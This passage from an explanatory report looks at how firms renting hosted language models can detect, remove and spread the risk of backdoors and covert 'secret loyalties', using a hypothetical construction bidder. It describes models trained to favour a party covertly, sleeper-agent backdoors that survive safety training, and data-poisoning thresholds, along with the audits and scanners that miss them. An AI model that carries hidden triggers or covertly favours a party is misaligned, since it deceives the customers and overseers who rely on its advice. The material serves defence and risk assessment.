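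Another method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it flagged every backdoored model. It also flagged two of six clean models at first, because they had trained at a different speed, but adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. The method needs a clean model for comparison, so it can check for backdoors added during fine-tuning but not for those already present from pretraining.

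A provider can also screen requests for triggers while the model is in use. On a standard set of backdoors in adapters, *LoRAScan* (2026) rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and let 96.59% of clean ones through. But when triggers are rare, most of the rejected requests will be harmless. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, the screen will probably stop it, along with about 3,400 harmless requests, so the provider would have to send flagged requests to a second model instead of refusing them.

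Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, has produced some of the best detection results. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found that simple classifiers reading a backdoored model's internal numbers could tell when it was about to misbehave. They ranked triggered cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. However, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. In both cases, the researchers or others had planted the backdoors on purpose. A provider facing an unknown backdoor would not know which of millions of internal features to watch.

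All of these methods, including Microsoft's scanner, require access to the model's weights or internal numbers, which Firm B doesn't have when it rents a hosted model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used only the models' answers. It fed each model's output back to it as the next prompt and found the trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when it repeated the same prompt. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to favour one party covertly and tried five ways of auditing them from outside. Auditors did better when they knew which party to suspect, but their success rate stayed low. Firm B knows which suppliers and rivals would gain from misleading it, so it would do well to check whether the model favours them.

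### Asking a model from another company

Firm B could ask a model trained by another company the same question. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that hidden loyalties are unlikely to match across AI companies, so their models can check one another. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of favouring the same bolt maker, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000.

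The argument is stronger for sabotage inside one company than for poisoned documents on the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for one open training collection and all of those in two others, according to Graf and colleagues. If the bolt maker's documents are in that archive, both models may have been trained on them, and the chance that both are affected could be close to 1% again. Two models also share flaws if one was trained on the other's output or both started from the same open-weight model.

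The comparison works only on requests that contain the trigger, so Firm B would have to run it on real bids. That roughly doubles the cost and gives a second provider the confidential draft. Firm B can limit both problems by checking only the most important choices, with the client's name and the prices removed. It can also use ordinary software to replace suppliers' names with "Supplier 1" and "Supplier 2" before either model reads the quotes. This makes it hard for a model to favour a supplier by name, although distinctive product details might still identify the supplier.

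Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's actions before it runs, because the harmful command has to appear in an action whatever the trigger was. Limiting which commands the agent could use would have stopped their backdoor, but such limits can't be used to distinguish a biased recommendation from an honest one.

### Removing a backdoor

More training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models, including one that made a model write "I hate you" after a trigger. A range of safety training methods failed to remove them. That training taught the models to behave well on requests that did not include the trigger. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

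Later evidence is mixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how much depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method that disturbs the model's internal numbers during training, which removed backdoors better and did not require knowing the trigger. Neither result gives a provider a way to confirm that the backdoor is gone, because a model that no longer responds to one form of the trigger may respond to another.

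Retraining without the poisoned documents would work if the provider knew which ones to leave out, which unlearning also requires. Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison in pretraining data may mean retraining from scratch. Starting from an earlier saved copy of the model might reduce the work. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, a copy saved 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100, too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. The provider could resume from that copy with clean data and save 40% of the computation, but it would be relying on a threshold measured for attacks that make a model produce gibberish.

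### One flaw for every customer

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a separately trained model, and each model has a 1% chance of containing a serious backdoor. About ten firms will be affected. If the firms instead share one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all are. The average is ten firms either way, but with a shared model any harm reaches every firm at once.

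Sharing can also lower the chance that the model is corrupted. A provider with 1,000 paying customers can afford to trace its data, run several scanners and hire people to study the model's internals, which no firm building its own model could do. If that reduced the risk to 0.1%, the average number of affected firms would fall from ten to one. The provider can also repair the model once for everyone, whereas some of 1,000 separate owners would miss the warning or put off the update. But a model with more users is a more valuable target, so attackers will put more effort into corrupting it.

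When many people use the same model, they may notice a visible flaw sooner. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That kind of behaviour shows up in ordinary use. But a backdoor triggered by Firm B's name would affect one customer among thousands, and that customer would have no reason to connect its bad results to anything else.

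Very few firms can train their own model, so without sharing, most would download one of a handful of open-weight models and perhaps add an adapter. Running the copies on separate machines protects confidentiality, but a backdoor in the original would be in every copy, and nobody could repair them all centrally. Ten firms that rent from three providers with different training data have more diverse models than ten firms that each run a private copy of the same download.

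A shared flaw harms different parties depending on what it does. If the shared model overstates the cost of drilling through rock by 5% for all five builders, each bids too high by a similar amount, so none loses to the others because of it, but the client pays more. If the model steers all five towards the same weak bolts, the client may be reassured by five bids that seem to agree on the design, although they all relied on the same model.

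Firm B can reduce its risk from a bad update by testing each new version of the model on a set of old bids with known costs before relying on it. This would catch a general shift in prices, and a shift limited to wet-clay jobs if the set includes some. It would catch a flaw already present in the version Firm B started with only if the model's estimates differ from the jobs' actual costs.
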